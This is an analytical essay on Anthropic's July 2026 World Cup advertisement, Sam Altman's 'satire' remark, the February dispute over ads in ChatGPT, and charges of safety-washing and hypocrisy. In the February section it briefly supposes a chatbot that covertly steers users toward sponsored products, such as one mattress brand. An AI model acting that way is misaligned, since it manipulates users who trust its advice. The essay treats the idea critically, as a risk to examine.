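On the evening of Monday 13 July 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X, "i thought this was satire". Two news headlines about the film featured his remark, though he had a commercial reason to dislike the film. TechRadar opened its headline with the remark but told readers that Altman was "not the most neutral of observers". The headline of IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's New AI Ad Is So Disturbing* (2026) treated the remark as sincere and explained that the film was too disturbing to seem real. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's dark new AI ad rattles viewers online* reported it as a joke, which is much more likely. When Altman posted, the film had been online for four days and had been shown on television during the World Cup, and the head of the main rival company would surely have known it was real.

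Anthropic doesn't seem to have replied to Altman in public. TechRadar's article, published four days after the post, mentions no reply. IBTimes UK reported that the film had 3.3 million views on X by 15 July, and some of those viewers presumably found it through Altman.

### Does the film look like satire?

Satire mocks people or institutions, often by exaggerating what they do until it looks foolish. Parody is satire that imitates a particular manner. Telling someone that you took their sincere work for satire is a familiar insult, because it implies that the work is already too exaggerated for a satirist to add anything. Altman's joke describes the opposite of the mistake in Poe's law, an internet saying named after Nathan Poe. In a 2005 forum post, Poe argued that without an obvious sign of humour, somebody will always mistake a parody of creationists for the real thing.

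The joke's natural target is Anthropic's habit of worrying aloud about the technology it sells. OpenAI's staff had complained about this before. During February's Super Bowl, OpenAI employee Daniel Steigman wrote that he preferred his company's "positive outlook on AI" to Anthropic's negative one. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reposted the comment and called this a fundamental difference between the companies, according to Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash*. On this reading, Altman meant that Anthropic had become so gloomy that it resembled a parody of itself.

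Parts of the film support him. It cuts from the question about brakes to rows of headstones, a blunt pairing that a comedian making fun of Anthropic might well have chosen. Anthropic also asks who will hit the brakes while being one of the companies speeding up AI development. A parodist could also have used the contrast with Anthropic's earlier advertising. The billboards it put up around San Francisco in May 2025 read "AI that you can trust", according to Goldman, and fourteen months later it paid to broadcast the question "Can AI be trusted?"

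But satire has to make somebody look foolish, and the film doesn't ridicule anyone. Its speakers sound sincere, and several of their hopes, such as becoming a better teacher and a better mom, are too modest to be funny. The quoted lines also don't mention Anthropic, which would be odd in a parody of the company. By contrast, the technology talk show TBPN made a spoof website in February whose name, Claude With Ads, was enough to reveal the joke.

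The film resembles satire mostly because Anthropic sponsored it. If a trade union or a children's charity had paid for the same voices and pictures, viewers might have found the film heavy-handed, but few would have suspected a spoof. Altman had noticed a real mismatch between the message and the company sending it, but the mismatch would be the same whether the company truly feared its own technology or was only pretending to.

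The joke also has a more generous reading. Anthropic's previous big television campaign was a satire made by the same agency. Anyone who remembered those advertisements, as Altman certainly did, had some reason to expect another comedy.

### The February quarrel

On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. Altman had once described advertising as a "last resort", but Storyboard18 reports that he cited the immense cost of running AI systems and the need to serve people who would rather not pay. OpenAI promised that advertisements would never influence ChatGPT's answers. Labelled advertisements would appear below the answers when a separate AI system detected that the user might want to buy something.

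Anthropic responded on 4 February by promising to keep Claude free of advertising and releasing four short films. The agency Mother made them under the title "A Time and a Place", and Famous Campaigns names Jeff Low as the director. Each film begins with a question that people really ask chatbots, and human actors play the chatbots. In one, a man wants to communicate better with his mother. The chatbot, played by a woman in a therapist's chair, starts with helpful advice and then recommends a dating service called Golden Encounters. In another, a conversation about fitness turns into a pitch for insoles that make the wearer taller. TechRadar's *'I wonder why Anthropic would go for something so clearly dishonest'* explains that the products are imaginary. The films had one-word headings such as "Betrayal" and "Deception", and each ended with "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Anthropic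 bought Super Bowl time for two of them, and the film about the mother ran shortly before kick-off.

Altman replied on X the same day. He wrote that the films were funny and that he had laughed, but he wondered why Anthropic would "go for something so clearly dishonest". His main argument was that OpenAI's most important advertising principle ruled out what the films showed, a chatbot slipping a sales pitch into its advice. He said OpenAI was "not stupid" and knew that users would reject such advertisements. *Sam Altman slams Anthropic's Super Bowl ad as clearly dishonest and doublespeak* (2026) reports that he also accused Anthropic of doublespeak, meaning language that disguises or reverses the truth. That page is of uncertain origin, but eWeek's *Anthropic Just Dropped a Super Bowl Attack Ad on OpenAI* quotes the start of what seems to be the same sentence, in which Altman calls the dishonesty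 "on brand for Anthropic". PPC Land's *Sam Altman calls Anthropic's Super Bowl ads dishonest in live interview* reports that he made the charge more mildly on TBPN the next day, saying that using a deceptive advertisement to criticise deceptive advertisements didn't sit right with him.

Altman also wrote that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people", while OpenAI had to reach billions who couldn't pay for subscriptions. He claimed that more Texans used ChatGPT for free than people in the United States used Claude. He also called Anthropic "authoritarian". Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026) quotes OpenAI's marketing chief, Kate Rouch, taking up that theme with a play on one of the films' headings: "Real betrayal isn't ads. It's control."

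Anthropic set out its side in an essay, "Claude is a space to think". It argued that conversations with a chatbot differ from web searches because people reveal more in them and often bring difficult problems. It also argued that a chatbot that earns money from advertising has two aims that can conflict. In the essay's example, reported by eWeek, someone mentions sleeping badly, and the chatbot could look for the cause or steer the person towards a mattress. The essay did not rule out a change of policy, however, and PPC Land notes that the company promised to "be transparent about our reasons" if it ever had to revisit it.

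Altman was right about where the advertisements would go. The films show pitches inside the answers, which OpenAI had published a rule against, and a viewer who didn't know about the rule could have been misled about OpenAI's plans for ChatGPT. But "clearly dishonest" is too strong, because the films are obvious exaggerations, they don't name OpenAI, and their closing line was true. There was also no product yet for them to misrepresent, since Altman said on 5 February that OpenAI's test hadn't started. The two companies were arguing about what OpenAI would do in the future, and OpenAI's evidence for its side was its own promise.

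There were reasons to doubt the promise. The Information had reported in December that OpenAI employees were considering ways to favour sponsored content in ChatGPT's answers. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, pointed out that users can't inspect how OpenAI trains its models, so they couldn't tell whether answers had begun to slightly favour one product. Altman's assurance that users would rebel holds only for advertising they notice. They would notice Golden Encounters, but they might never notice a chatbot that recommended one brand of mattress slightly more often than it should.

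The Decoder's *Altman claims ChatGPT has more users in Texas alone than Claude* suggests he may be right about the films but points out the irony that in 2023 Altman himself warned that AI would achieve "superhuman persuasion" well before it matched general human intelligence. The access argument is a serious defence of having advertisements at all, but it has no bearing on whether Anthropic described them fairly. Claude also had a free version, and the number of Texans using ChatGPT is irrelevant.

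If anything in the affair deserved to be called doublespeak, it was a later denial by Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, more than the films. She told *Good Morning America* that the advertising wasn't meant to be about OpenAI or "any other company other than us". The campaign's awards entry, in D&AD's *A Time and a Place*, contradicts her by describing the films as showing "just how unfunny our competitor's motives really are".

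Later events favoured each company on a different point. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* reported in March that the trial had not affected consumer trust, by the company's own measures. In August OpenAI brought advertising to Brazil, with a setting on by default that uses people's past conversations to choose which ads they see, according to Jornal de Brasília's *ChatGPT lança propaganda no Brasil e pode usar conversas para direcionar anúncio* (2026). Meio & Mensagem's *OpenAI fatura US$ 1 bilhão com anúncios no ChatGPT* (2026) reported that by the end of that month the advertising business was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. In September OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", chatbots that a business sponsors and that users can talk to after clicking an advertisement. Because users have to click first, these chatbots do not take them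 by surprise as the advertising in Anthropic's films does. But Anthropic's broader objection to using intimate conversations to sell things looks stronger than it did in February.

### What the marketers thought

Most marketing commentators quoted in the press thought Anthropic won the February exchange. Mark Ritson, an Australian marketing writer, called the campaign the AI industry's first effective piece of brand strategy. Scott Galloway, a marketing professor and podcaster, thought it worked because it recognised how many people use chatbots as therapists. Such users would feel betrayed if they confessed to depression and were then pitched a drug. Galloway also compared the films with Apple's "1984", the Super Bowl commercial that cast IBM as Big Brother (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Scott Galloway on why that Anthropic Super Bowl ad*).

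Galloway considered Altman's long reply a mistake. He argued that a market leader shouldn't mention its competitors, and that Altman had confirmed Anthropic was a serious threat by writing an essay when a brief compliment would have been enough. The advice is sensible, but one of Galloway's examples is wrong. He said that Hertz never referred to Avis, its smaller rival in car hire. In 1966, Hertz ran a campaign that answered Avis by name, after Avis had spent years advertising itself as the hard-working number two. Galloway's prediction that Anthropic would be worth more than OpenAI within twelve months held up better. By July, Landymore was already calling Anthropic the world's most valuable AI startup, though business customers probably had far more to do with that than the insoles advertisement.

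TBPN Digest's *Anthropic's Super Bowl ad campaign* (2026) warned that the campaign could make people distrust chatbots in general, including Claude, and that Anthropic would look hypocritical if it ever sold advertising itself. A similar worry applies to the July film, which raises doubts about AI as a whole and then asks viewers to think well of one company that makes it.

On 26 June the film about the mother and the film about fitness shared the Film Grand Prix at Cannes, in a category with 1,469 entries. In Cannes Lions' *Final winners announced for Glass* (2026), the jury president, Pelle Sjoenell, praised a challenger for turning the market leader's own announcement against it, "like corporate aikido". The prize is good evidence that the films were well made and daring, but it doesn't answer Altman's complaint, because Cannes juries don't rule on whether an advertisement is fair to a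 competitor.

### From an essay to a joke

Altman posted his five words about the new film 17 days after the award. He probably wrote so little because he had nothing to rebut. The July film doesn't mention OpenAI or its products, whereas the February films attacked a business that OpenAI was about to launch. He could instead have been taking Galloway's advice, since a short joke makes its author look much less defensive than an essay does, but that explanation is less simple.

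The February reply was better evidence than the joke, even if it was worse public relations. Altman claimed that OpenAI had a rule and that the films showed something the rule forbade. Journalists could look up the rule, watch the films and decide how far he was right, and several did. His bias hardly mattered, because readers didn't have to take his word. They can't check the joke in the same way, because he didn't identify a false statement in the film or even say which part seemed satirical. Anyone who accepts it is relying on his judgement.

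Altman gains when people think less of Anthropic, so his judgement is weak evidence about the film, though not worthless. Its weight depends on how much likelier he would be to say it if it were true than if it were false. Suppose, using invented figures, that he would mock a bad Anthropic film nine times in ten and a good one six times in ten. Someone who thought the film equally likely to be good or bad should then move from 50% to 60% confidence that it is bad, since 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. If he would mock both equally often, his remark shouldn't change their confidence at all.

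By the same reasoning, Altman's praise in February deserves more weight. If he would admit to laughing at a rival's film 30% of the time when it was funny and 5% of the time when it wasn't, his admission should raise someone's confidence that the film was funny from 50% to about 86%. Lawyers similarly give more weight to statements against a person's own interest. The praise helped him somewhat, since conceding a point makes a critic look fair, but he could have attacked the films without it.

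Altman runs one of the few companies that build the most advanced AI, so his expertise is a reason to listen to him on some subjects. If he had written that Anthropic was exaggerating a danger, or neglecting one that it talked about, his opinion would have deserved serious attention, even after allowing for his interest as a competitor. But he has no special knowledge of how an advertisement strikes people watching football. His opinion on whether it resembles satire is no more expert than an ordinary viewer's, though it reaches far more people.

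### OpenAI's advertising and Altman's own warnings

OpenAI was also advertising in those weeks. Meio & Mensagem's *OpenAI e Anthropic* (2026), published on the day of Altman's post, compared the two companies' new campaigns and found that they took distinct approaches. OpenAI's campaign was for GPT-Live, a voice model that can listen and speak at the same time and says "mmm" or "yeah" to show that it is listening. The campaign shows three lively older women using the model to add to their already busy lives. Hall (2026), in *ChatGPT upends the lonely granny cliché in new campaign*, called the campaign fun and unexpected and gave it 8 on the creative scale, the same score she had given Anthropic's film four days before.

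OpenAI also had a stake in the World Cup. In June it launched a campaign with the Argentine footballer Lionel Messi, who used ChatGPT to make a picture of himself inspired by his country's colours, as Bartolome (2026) reports in *Leo Messi fronts OpenAI campaign helping fans create, connect, and celebrate football*. Anthropic then showed its film during an Argentina match. MediaPost's *OpenAI Embraces Retro Ads To Humanize AI Ahead Of IPO* (2026) connected OpenAI's advertising that month with a possible stock market listing. Altman was therefore mocking the film of a company that competed with his for the same television audience and, before long, perhaps for the same investors.

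The GPT-Live advertisement is easier to judge than Anthropic's film, because people can try the product. Altman admitted in February that ChatGPT's voice feature needed a new model, and promised a great one by the end of the year. But an advertisement about a pleasant voice doesn't have to address anyone's fears, and Hall's description doesn't suggest that this one tried to. It is therefore less likely than Anthropic's film to look like satire, but that doesn't mean OpenAI is any more honest about the dangers of AI.

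Altman has elsewhere spoken plainly about the dangers that Anthropic's headstones only hint at. In 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. On 16 May 2023 he told a US Senate hearing that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". Later that month he and Dario Amodei both signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

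Altman may not be a hypocrite. Someone can believe that AI might kill people and still think a cemetery in a commercial break is absurd. He may also have come to think that frightening messages do harm. After a man threw a Molotov cocktail at his house earlier in the year, Altman asked the public to calm the debate over AI. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, asked in reply who had inflamed it. The attack would be a serious reason to dislike a film that opens on a burning house, though Altman didn't give it as one.

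Even if Altman were clearly a hypocrite, that wouldn't make the film good. Dismissing a criticism because the critic is a hypocrite is a fallacy that philosophers call *tu quoque* ("you too"). It fails because a critic's conduct doesn't change the thing he is criticising. A smoker who says that smoking is harmful is still right. If Altman's warnings show that he didn't mean his joke, viewers have one fewer reason to think badly of the film, but no new reason to think well of it. Likewise, OpenAI's use of private conversations to choose advertisements in Brazil may embarrass Altman, but it doesn't make the February films accurate about where the advertisements would appear.

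## The charge that the film turns AI risk into brand image

Altman never explained why he found the film ridiculous, but other critics complained that Anthropic had used the dangers of AI to make itself look good. Some objected because this weakens the warnings of people with nothing to sell. Others thought that a company building the technology lacked the standing to warn anyone about it.

### What safety-washing means

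Safety-washing is using talk of safety to improve a company's image without matching conduct. The word is modeled on "greenwashing", which the American environmentalist Jay Westerveld introduced in a 1986 essay about hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the sake of the planet but did little else for it and saved on laundry. One person who worked on AI ethics recalls hearing "safety-washing" often in 2018, and it spread through the online forums of the AI safety community in 2022 and 2023. The film's critics are talking about the company's image, but *Safety Washing*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, gives the term a separate technical meaning, in which the usual tests make language models look safer than they are.

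A company can be guilty of safety-washing without lying. Its chief executive may sincerely worry about AI while the company advertises more care than its decisions show. A cynical company that funds excellent safety research only because customers like it would not be safety-washing. So proof that Anthropic's leaders are sincere would not clear the company, though much of the argument has been about their sincerity.

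Showing that a company's conduct falls short is harder in AI than in pollution. A commenter on *Beware safety-washing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions, whereas nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. This uncertainty is a good reason to be cautious when judging a company's research. It matters less when the company has made promises, because outsiders can compare them with what it did.

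A sincere warning about the dangers of AI may still be good for business. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that the same statement can be both alarmist and advertising. He thinks the enormous investment in AI makes sense only if the technology is the most powerful in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could wipe out civilisation. In his view, such warnings help to sell AI whether or not the speaker intends it.

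Ordinary boasting leaves the danger out, but a warning about AI can be hard to separate from a boast. Fast Company Middle East reports that in May Dario Amodei warned that the world had only a narrow window to fix tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities that Anthropic's model Mythos had found. This warning was also an impressive claim about a product, but outsiders can at least check it, since the owners of the software can see whether the flaws are there.

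In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, used the name "criti-hype" for another practice related to safety-washing. He meant criticism that accepts a company's exaggerations about its product's power but presents that power as a threat instead of a benefit. Vinsel was complaining about academics, journalists and film-makers, but a company can also exaggerate the dangers of its own product. The linguist Emily Bender complained to the BBC that AI companies do this, and Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear mongering, faculty associate says* quotes her calling such warnings part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power". She thinks they draw attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

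Bender's complaint only partly fits the film. The headstones and the line about losing almost all jobs suggest a technology of immense power, but the film makes no claims for Claude. The crowd with scanned faces shows a harm that already exists. But none of the quoted lines mentions data centres or the people whose labour goes into AI, so the harms Bender wants discussed are mostly missing.

In its announcement, Anthropic gave four examples of what its mission had led it to do. It invests in safeguards against misuse and studies the behaviour and inner workings of AI models. It also gives scientists free access to its models and runs a fellowship that pairs early-career Claude users with non-profit organisations. The first two are real safety work. The other two spread the benefits of AI and also the use of Claude. But a company could do all four while building more powerful models as fast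 as it could, so they don't help answer the brakes question.

### Bensinger's argument about shared credibility

Rob Bensinger works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California. MIRI was warning about superintelligence long before Anthropic existed, and it wants governments to halt the attempt to build it. Bensinger therefore objects to the film as someone who takes the danger extremely seriously. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

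1. When a speaker uses a warning to polish its image, hearers have a reason to discount the warning.
2. The film uses warnings about AI in this way.
3. Everyone who gives such warnings shares their credibility, because hearers don't keep a separate account for each speaker.
4. The film therefore harms other people who warn about AI, and not only Anthropic.

Bensinger worries that people will stop listening. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that talk of danger leaves the public afraid of the whole industry.

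The first premise goes against the common rule of thumb that people usually believe a company when it criticizes its own product. That rule depends on the criticism being against the company's interest, which is also why Altman's laughter in February was better evidence than his joke in July. If a warning helps sell the product, people should trust it about as much as they trust other advertising.

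Viewers had reason to think that Anthropic stood to profit from this warning. It came from an advertising agency and ended on a slogan. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that in June the company suggested a slowdown in AI development, only days after filing confidentially for its stock market listing. Anthropic may still have meant the warning sincerely.

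The idea of shared credibility resembles the economist George Akerlof's 1970 account of the used-car market. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay only the price of an average one, so honest sellers lose money because of dishonest ones. Some honest sellers then give up, and the cars on offer get worse. By analogy, if the public can't tell a scientist's concern from concern expressed to promote a brand, the scientist loses credibility because of the advertising and may decide that speaking up isn't worth it.

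After resigning from Anthropic in September, the researcher Jacob Coxon wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Serazio still counted this warning as part of the sales pitch, and the Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria. Everyone else loses* called the episode "an op". But Coxon no longer worked for the company, and had probably given up millions of dollars in shares by leaving.

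But the suspicion is older than the film. Bloomberg Government wrote in June that critics had "long accused" Anthropic of "doom marketing". Coxon had also worked for Anthropic until that month, so people could more easily mistake his warning for company publicity than they could a professor's. His disclaimer is good evidence that suspicion of one person's warning can hurt another's, but it shows little about how much the film added to the existing suspicion.

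The Daily Wire's article also suggests that people may distrust those who raise a concern without dismissing the concern itself. Right after calling the episode an op, it argued that people should take the concerns seriously even if those raising them had bad motives. Bensinger could reply that this is how a generous reader responds, and that most people who think they have recognized a sales pitch don't go on to investigate its subject.

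*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) offers a way to check the warnings without trusting any company. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who has written about AI risk for many years, cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the method behind current AI. Alexander is careless in writing that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, since he has just said that Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger. The survey is better evidence because it doesn't depend on one person's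 history.

Alexander's evidence is a good reply to a reader who suspects that companies invented the danger, but it is much less useful for someone half-watching a football match, who won't look up a survey afterwards. Bensinger's argument is mainly about that viewer. Even in that case, he has to weigh the harm against a benefit, since Anthropic put the brakes question to a World Cup audience that MIRI could hardly have afforded to reach.

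People who warn about AI can also publicly distance themselves from Anthropic. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges. The statement came out on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined the statement too. Amodei had signed the Center's own one-sentence statement on extinction risk three years earlier.

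The statement is difficult to use as evidence about AI risk because its signatories agree on very little in this debate besides Anthropic. In addition to Soares, they include the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long been sceptical of predictions of AI doom, and Guillaume Verdon, a founder of a movement for faster technological progress. Still, the list shows that some of the people most afraid of AI don't regard Anthropic as their spokesman, which helps with the problem Bensinger describes.

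### The charge of hypocrisy

Landymore thought Anthropic was putting on a concerned face, and the Instagram commenter in Beer's article thought gloom was its business model. Neither set out the reasoning in full. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, had done so a few weeks before the film, in an opinion piece for the New York Times and a shorter post on his own site. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls the practice "doom trolling". Applied to Anthropic, the argument is:

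1. Anthropic warns that AI may do enormous harm.
2. Anthropic builds some of the most powerful AI in the world.
3. Nobody who believes such a warning can be justified in continuing to build the thing.
4. So either Anthropic doesn't believe its warning and is frightening people for gain, or it does believe it and ought to stop.

Newport thinks both possibilities are monstrous. If the companies believe what they say, he wants them to stop work at once and spend everything they have on making their rivals stop. If they don't, he suspects them of trying to make their products seem more powerful before selling shares, or to attract engineers who share these fears. West Coast Stat Views' *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026), which reproduces much of the opinion piece, includes another motive, regulatory capture, which Newport takes from the investor David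 Sacks. In regulatory capture, a company encourages rules that its smaller competitors will struggle to meet.

Newport compares Anthropic with an imaginary Ford that announces its F-150 trucks might soon burst into flames and regrets that it can't do anything about it. The real Ford did warn of fires in F-150s in 2018, when it recalled about two million of them because a seat belt part could start one. The comparison hurts Anthropic because Ford offered a repair with its warning, whereas the film moves from fears to hopes without offering a remedy for the fears.

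The comparison with Ford is unfair in one respect. When Ford takes a truck off the road, other companies' trucks don't become more dangerous. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, other companies would go on building advanced AI, and an accident with one of their systems could harm people who had never bought it. Whether Anthropic should stop therefore depends partly on what its rivals would do next, a question Ford doesn't face.

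The suggestion that Anthropic can't believe its own warnings is the weaker half of the argument. People often keep doing work they think is dangerous, for money, out of loyalty or because they hope to do it better than others would. Continuing to build AI is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic doesn't believe the warnings. Newport sees no path from useful products of this kind to catastrophe, so he may find the cynical explanation more attractive than someone who takes the danger seriously would.

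Newport also proposed that if the companies kept "doom trolling", the public should respond with ridicule instead of dread, and he wrote that Anthropic's white papers already bordered on satire. Within a month Altman, whom Newport also criticises, had made much the same joke about the film.

### Anthropic's bet on being at the frontier

Anthropic's standing reply is that the third premise is false. In the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how Claude should think and behave, the company admits that it is building a technology it believes may be one of the most dangerous in history. It calls this "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming anyway, the company argues, it is better for developers who care about safety to be among those building the most capable models than to leave that work to others.

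An earlier essay, "Core Views on AI Safety" (2023), adds a reason from research. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable models, and some safety methods work only on large ones, so researchers need access to such models to study either. A company that didn't develop frontier models would be limited to studying the problems of older ones.

The reply finds a gap in Newport's argument, because someone can believe the warning and still think that things would get worse if Anthropic alone stopped. But the bet is a good one only if Anthropic's presence lowers the danger, through safety research and influence on competitors and governments, more than it raises the danger by giving everyone a stronger rival to beat. Nobody can measure either effect with any confidence, and Anthropic earns a great deal of money if people accept its estimate.

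Anthropic's history gives reasons to worry about the second effect. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, left talks with Amodei believing that the company would not push the frontier forward. The writer Gwern Branwen got a similar impression from a conversation in 2022, that it would build strong models for research but release only ones that trailed its competitors' best. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as better than any model then available. Some employees have said that holding back was a priority at the time but never an explicit commitment. That may be true, but investors and safety researchers had supported the company partly because of what they thought it had promised.

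Another difficulty is that any developer can make the same bet. In 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that AI was almost certainly unstoppable, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. OpenAI grew out of that idea. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI and started another company on much the same reasoning. The reasoning may be right for some companies and not others, but each company that acts on it adds a competitor to the race.

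The bet also needs a point at which Anthropic would give it up, and the company used to have one. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy promised not to train more capable models without adequate safety measures. In February 2026, TIME reported that Anthropic had dropped this central pledge. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, explained that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone if competitors raced ahead. His explanation follows from the bet. It also means that when Anthropic paid to broadcast "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?" five months later, it was no longer promising to do so by itself.

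Newport noticed that Anthropic's June report took the same position. The company favoured slowing down if possible, but implied that it would keep going for as long as the least cautious developers did. Many readers mistook this for a call for a worldwide pause. On the correct reading, the film's "we" can only mean governments, or all the companies together.

A company in that position can still work for rules that bind everyone, as Newport also demands. Amodei has done some of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that the second part of Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" sets out five things that AI legislation needs to include. The MisAnthropic signatories say that the company has lobbied for regulation that serves itself. Anthropic's record in California partly supports both views. In 2024 it pressed for changes that weakened a safety bill, SB 1047, and then told the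 governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A year later it endorsed a milder bill, SB 53, which became law.

### Silence, tone and scrutiny

If Anthropic had said nothing about danger, people would have had a different and probably better complaint. A commenter on Newport's post made this point by citing the fossil fuel companies of the 1970s, which knew that their business posed grave risks and worked hard to hide them. Exxon's scientists forecast global warming with some accuracy from the late 1970s, and the company spent decades publicly casting doubt on the science. Another commenter replied that the comparison was far-fetched because AI companies advertise the harm while the oil companies hid it, and that both aimed to raise the value of their shares.

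Both readers may be right about motives, but hiding a danger is worse than advertising it, because even a self-interested warning gives people a chance to protect themselves. Newport wants AI companies to explain their products' benefits, justify the costs and say they don't intend any existential harm. A company that thinks the risk is small could do that honestly. But if its leaders privately believed the risk was serious, such cheerful advertising would start to look like Exxon's.

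This defence justifies speaking about the danger more than it justifies the film. Anthropic can publish its evidence, brief lawmakers or testify in public without a burning house or a slogan. Amodei himself doubts that advertising can recover the public's trust. In an August post that Willison (2026) reproduces, he rejected "a glitzy marketing campaign with a positive spin" and said that what would work was "actually curing cancer". He was dismissing advice to be more upbeat, and only half the film is upbeat, so he wasn't quite contradicting his own company. The remark is still awkward, coming five weeks after Anthropic released a polished film with a hopeful ending.

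Beer sympathised with Anthropic and called its advertising problem a Catch-22, because an AI company trivialises serious issues if its advertisement is too much fun and is accused of being disingenuous if it is too solemn. The two 2026 campaigns fit this description fairly well. The February comedies won prizes, and although Altman called them dishonest, few people complained that they trivialised anything. The July film was grave, and people accused it of being disingenuous, as Beer would have predicted.

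Beer's dilemma explains why the agency had a hard job, but it doesn't excuse the result. Both halves of the dilemma concern tone, whereas the charge of hypocrisy concerns the business Anthropic is in. The dilemma also leaves out a third option, advertising what the product does and discussing danger elsewhere. OpenAI did roughly that with its voice model in the same week. Such an advertisement risks being bland, and it is fair only if the company does discuss the danger elsewhere.

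Anthropic can also say that it exposed itself to criticism when it could have stayed quiet. ContentGrip argues that talk of responsibility raises the standard a company has to meet and makes its inconsistencies easier to attack, so the film becomes "a promise with operational consequences". The MisAnthropic Statement makes this kind of attack, opening with Anthropic's own warnings about AI that improves itself and then accusing the company of racing to build it. Critics would have found it harder to attack a company that had never issued those warnings.

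But the film gave critics less to use than this defence implies, because a company that raises doubts about its whole industry doesn't admit to any fault of its own. The promise of a public report gives them something firmer to hold Anthropic to.

### Evidence of sincerity

The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that a signal separates sincere senders from insincere ones only if sending it is a greater burden for the insincere. Television time costs a sincere company and a cynical one the same, so buying it is no evidence of sincerity, however much the company spends. Giving up a lead over competitors is better evidence, because the sacrifice is greatest for a company that only wants to win.

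Anthropic has sometimes acted against its commercial interest. It had trained the first version of Claude by the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became a household name. Anthropic passed up the chance to be first, though the decision is somewhat weaker evidence against the charge because the company couldn't have known how much it was giving up.

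Anthropic also risked a US military contract worth up to $200 million by refusing to drop its ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and it was then labelled a supply chain risk. The refusal also won it admirers, and within days Claude topped Apple's chart of free apps. Anthropic may have expected some of that. These limits also concern what people do with AI, so they show little about whether Anthropic would slow down over the dangers that the film's headstones suggest. The steps Amodei listed in his second essay, which Mowshowitz says Anthropic took unilaterally, are more relevant, though how much they prove depends on how much business Anthropic lost by taking them.

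Individuals have sometimes made clearer sacrifices. Alexander mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon made a similar sacrifice. Their conduct is strong evidence that some people inside these companies believe the warnings. It doesn't show that the employers they left are sincere, and Coxon resigned because he thought the race to superintelligence was "gambling with our lives".

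What people said in private, or before they had anything to sell, is also useful evidence, and Amodei does well by this standard. Alexander links to a 62-page record of an October 2013 conversation about the strategy of MIRI, where Bensinger now works. In it, two years before OpenAI existed, Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei hired Page Hedley as an adviser, and Hedley proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to avoid an arms race. According to the New Yorker, which Alexander quotes, Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise money and win.

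That history makes it very hard to believe that Amodei invented his fears to sell Claude. But it can't show what he would sacrifice because of them now that he runs a company worth more than a trillion dollars, since people often still hold beliefs they are no longer willing to act on.

Anthropic's consistency is more doubtful. When Anthropic filed the prospectus for its stock market listing, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #192* that the document showed how the company's messages to investors differed from its other rhetoric. Some difference is natural, since investors and television viewers want to know different things. The difference would count heavily against Anthropic only if the company treated a danger as grave in public and as negligible when asking for money. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concerns another inconsistency, in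 how the company's leaders describe their ties to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that did much to promote concern about AI. One commenter understood their reluctance to discuss these ties with journalists but thought it a mistake. The reluctance is evidence that the leaders care about image, but hardly evidence that they are indifferent to danger.

Anthropic's amended prospectus warns that the company "may imminently" reach the point its own safety policy defines as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes the warning in *AI #193*, found it a highly scary thing for a company to tell investors. The warning may be an admission against interest, but it is a weaker one than it looks. American law lets investors sue over serious omissions from a prospectus, so companies list every risk they can think of, and many investors would be delighted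 to hear that progress was about to accelerate. The warning is better evidence of consistency, because Anthropic gave it in a document where a misleading statement could lead to a lawsuit.

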